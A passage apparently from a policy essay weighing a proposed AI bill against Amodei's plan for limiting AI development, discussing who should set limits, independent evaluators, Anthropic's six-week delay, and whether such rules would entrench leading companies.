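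Liberals are unlikely to trust any of these bodies completely, and they don't have to. Legislators could set the limit themselves, in terms a court can apply, and let independent evaluators report publicly on whether companies comply. Officials would then have less to decide, but the limit would go out of date faster because Congress seldom revises technical statutes quickly.

The suspicion that AI companies want limits for their own benefit applies more to Amodei's plan than to the bill. If every developer had to advance at the same restricted speed, today's leaders, including Anthropic, would stay ahead. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can also bear the cost of on-site evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, so its managers had a lot to gain from a rule that made its position more secure.

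Its own delay is some evidence against this reading, since a company that only wanted to hold back rivals would not start by delaying its own work. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had been longer, because six weeks does fairly little harm to a market leader, particularly when its other research continues.

Few AI companies would back the bill to make money, because the leading ones could be dissolved under it for what their models can already do. Its charter system, however, could favor established companies. Once the pause ended, nobody could build advanced AI without the department's permission, and those companies would have the most lawyers and the longest safety records of any applicants.
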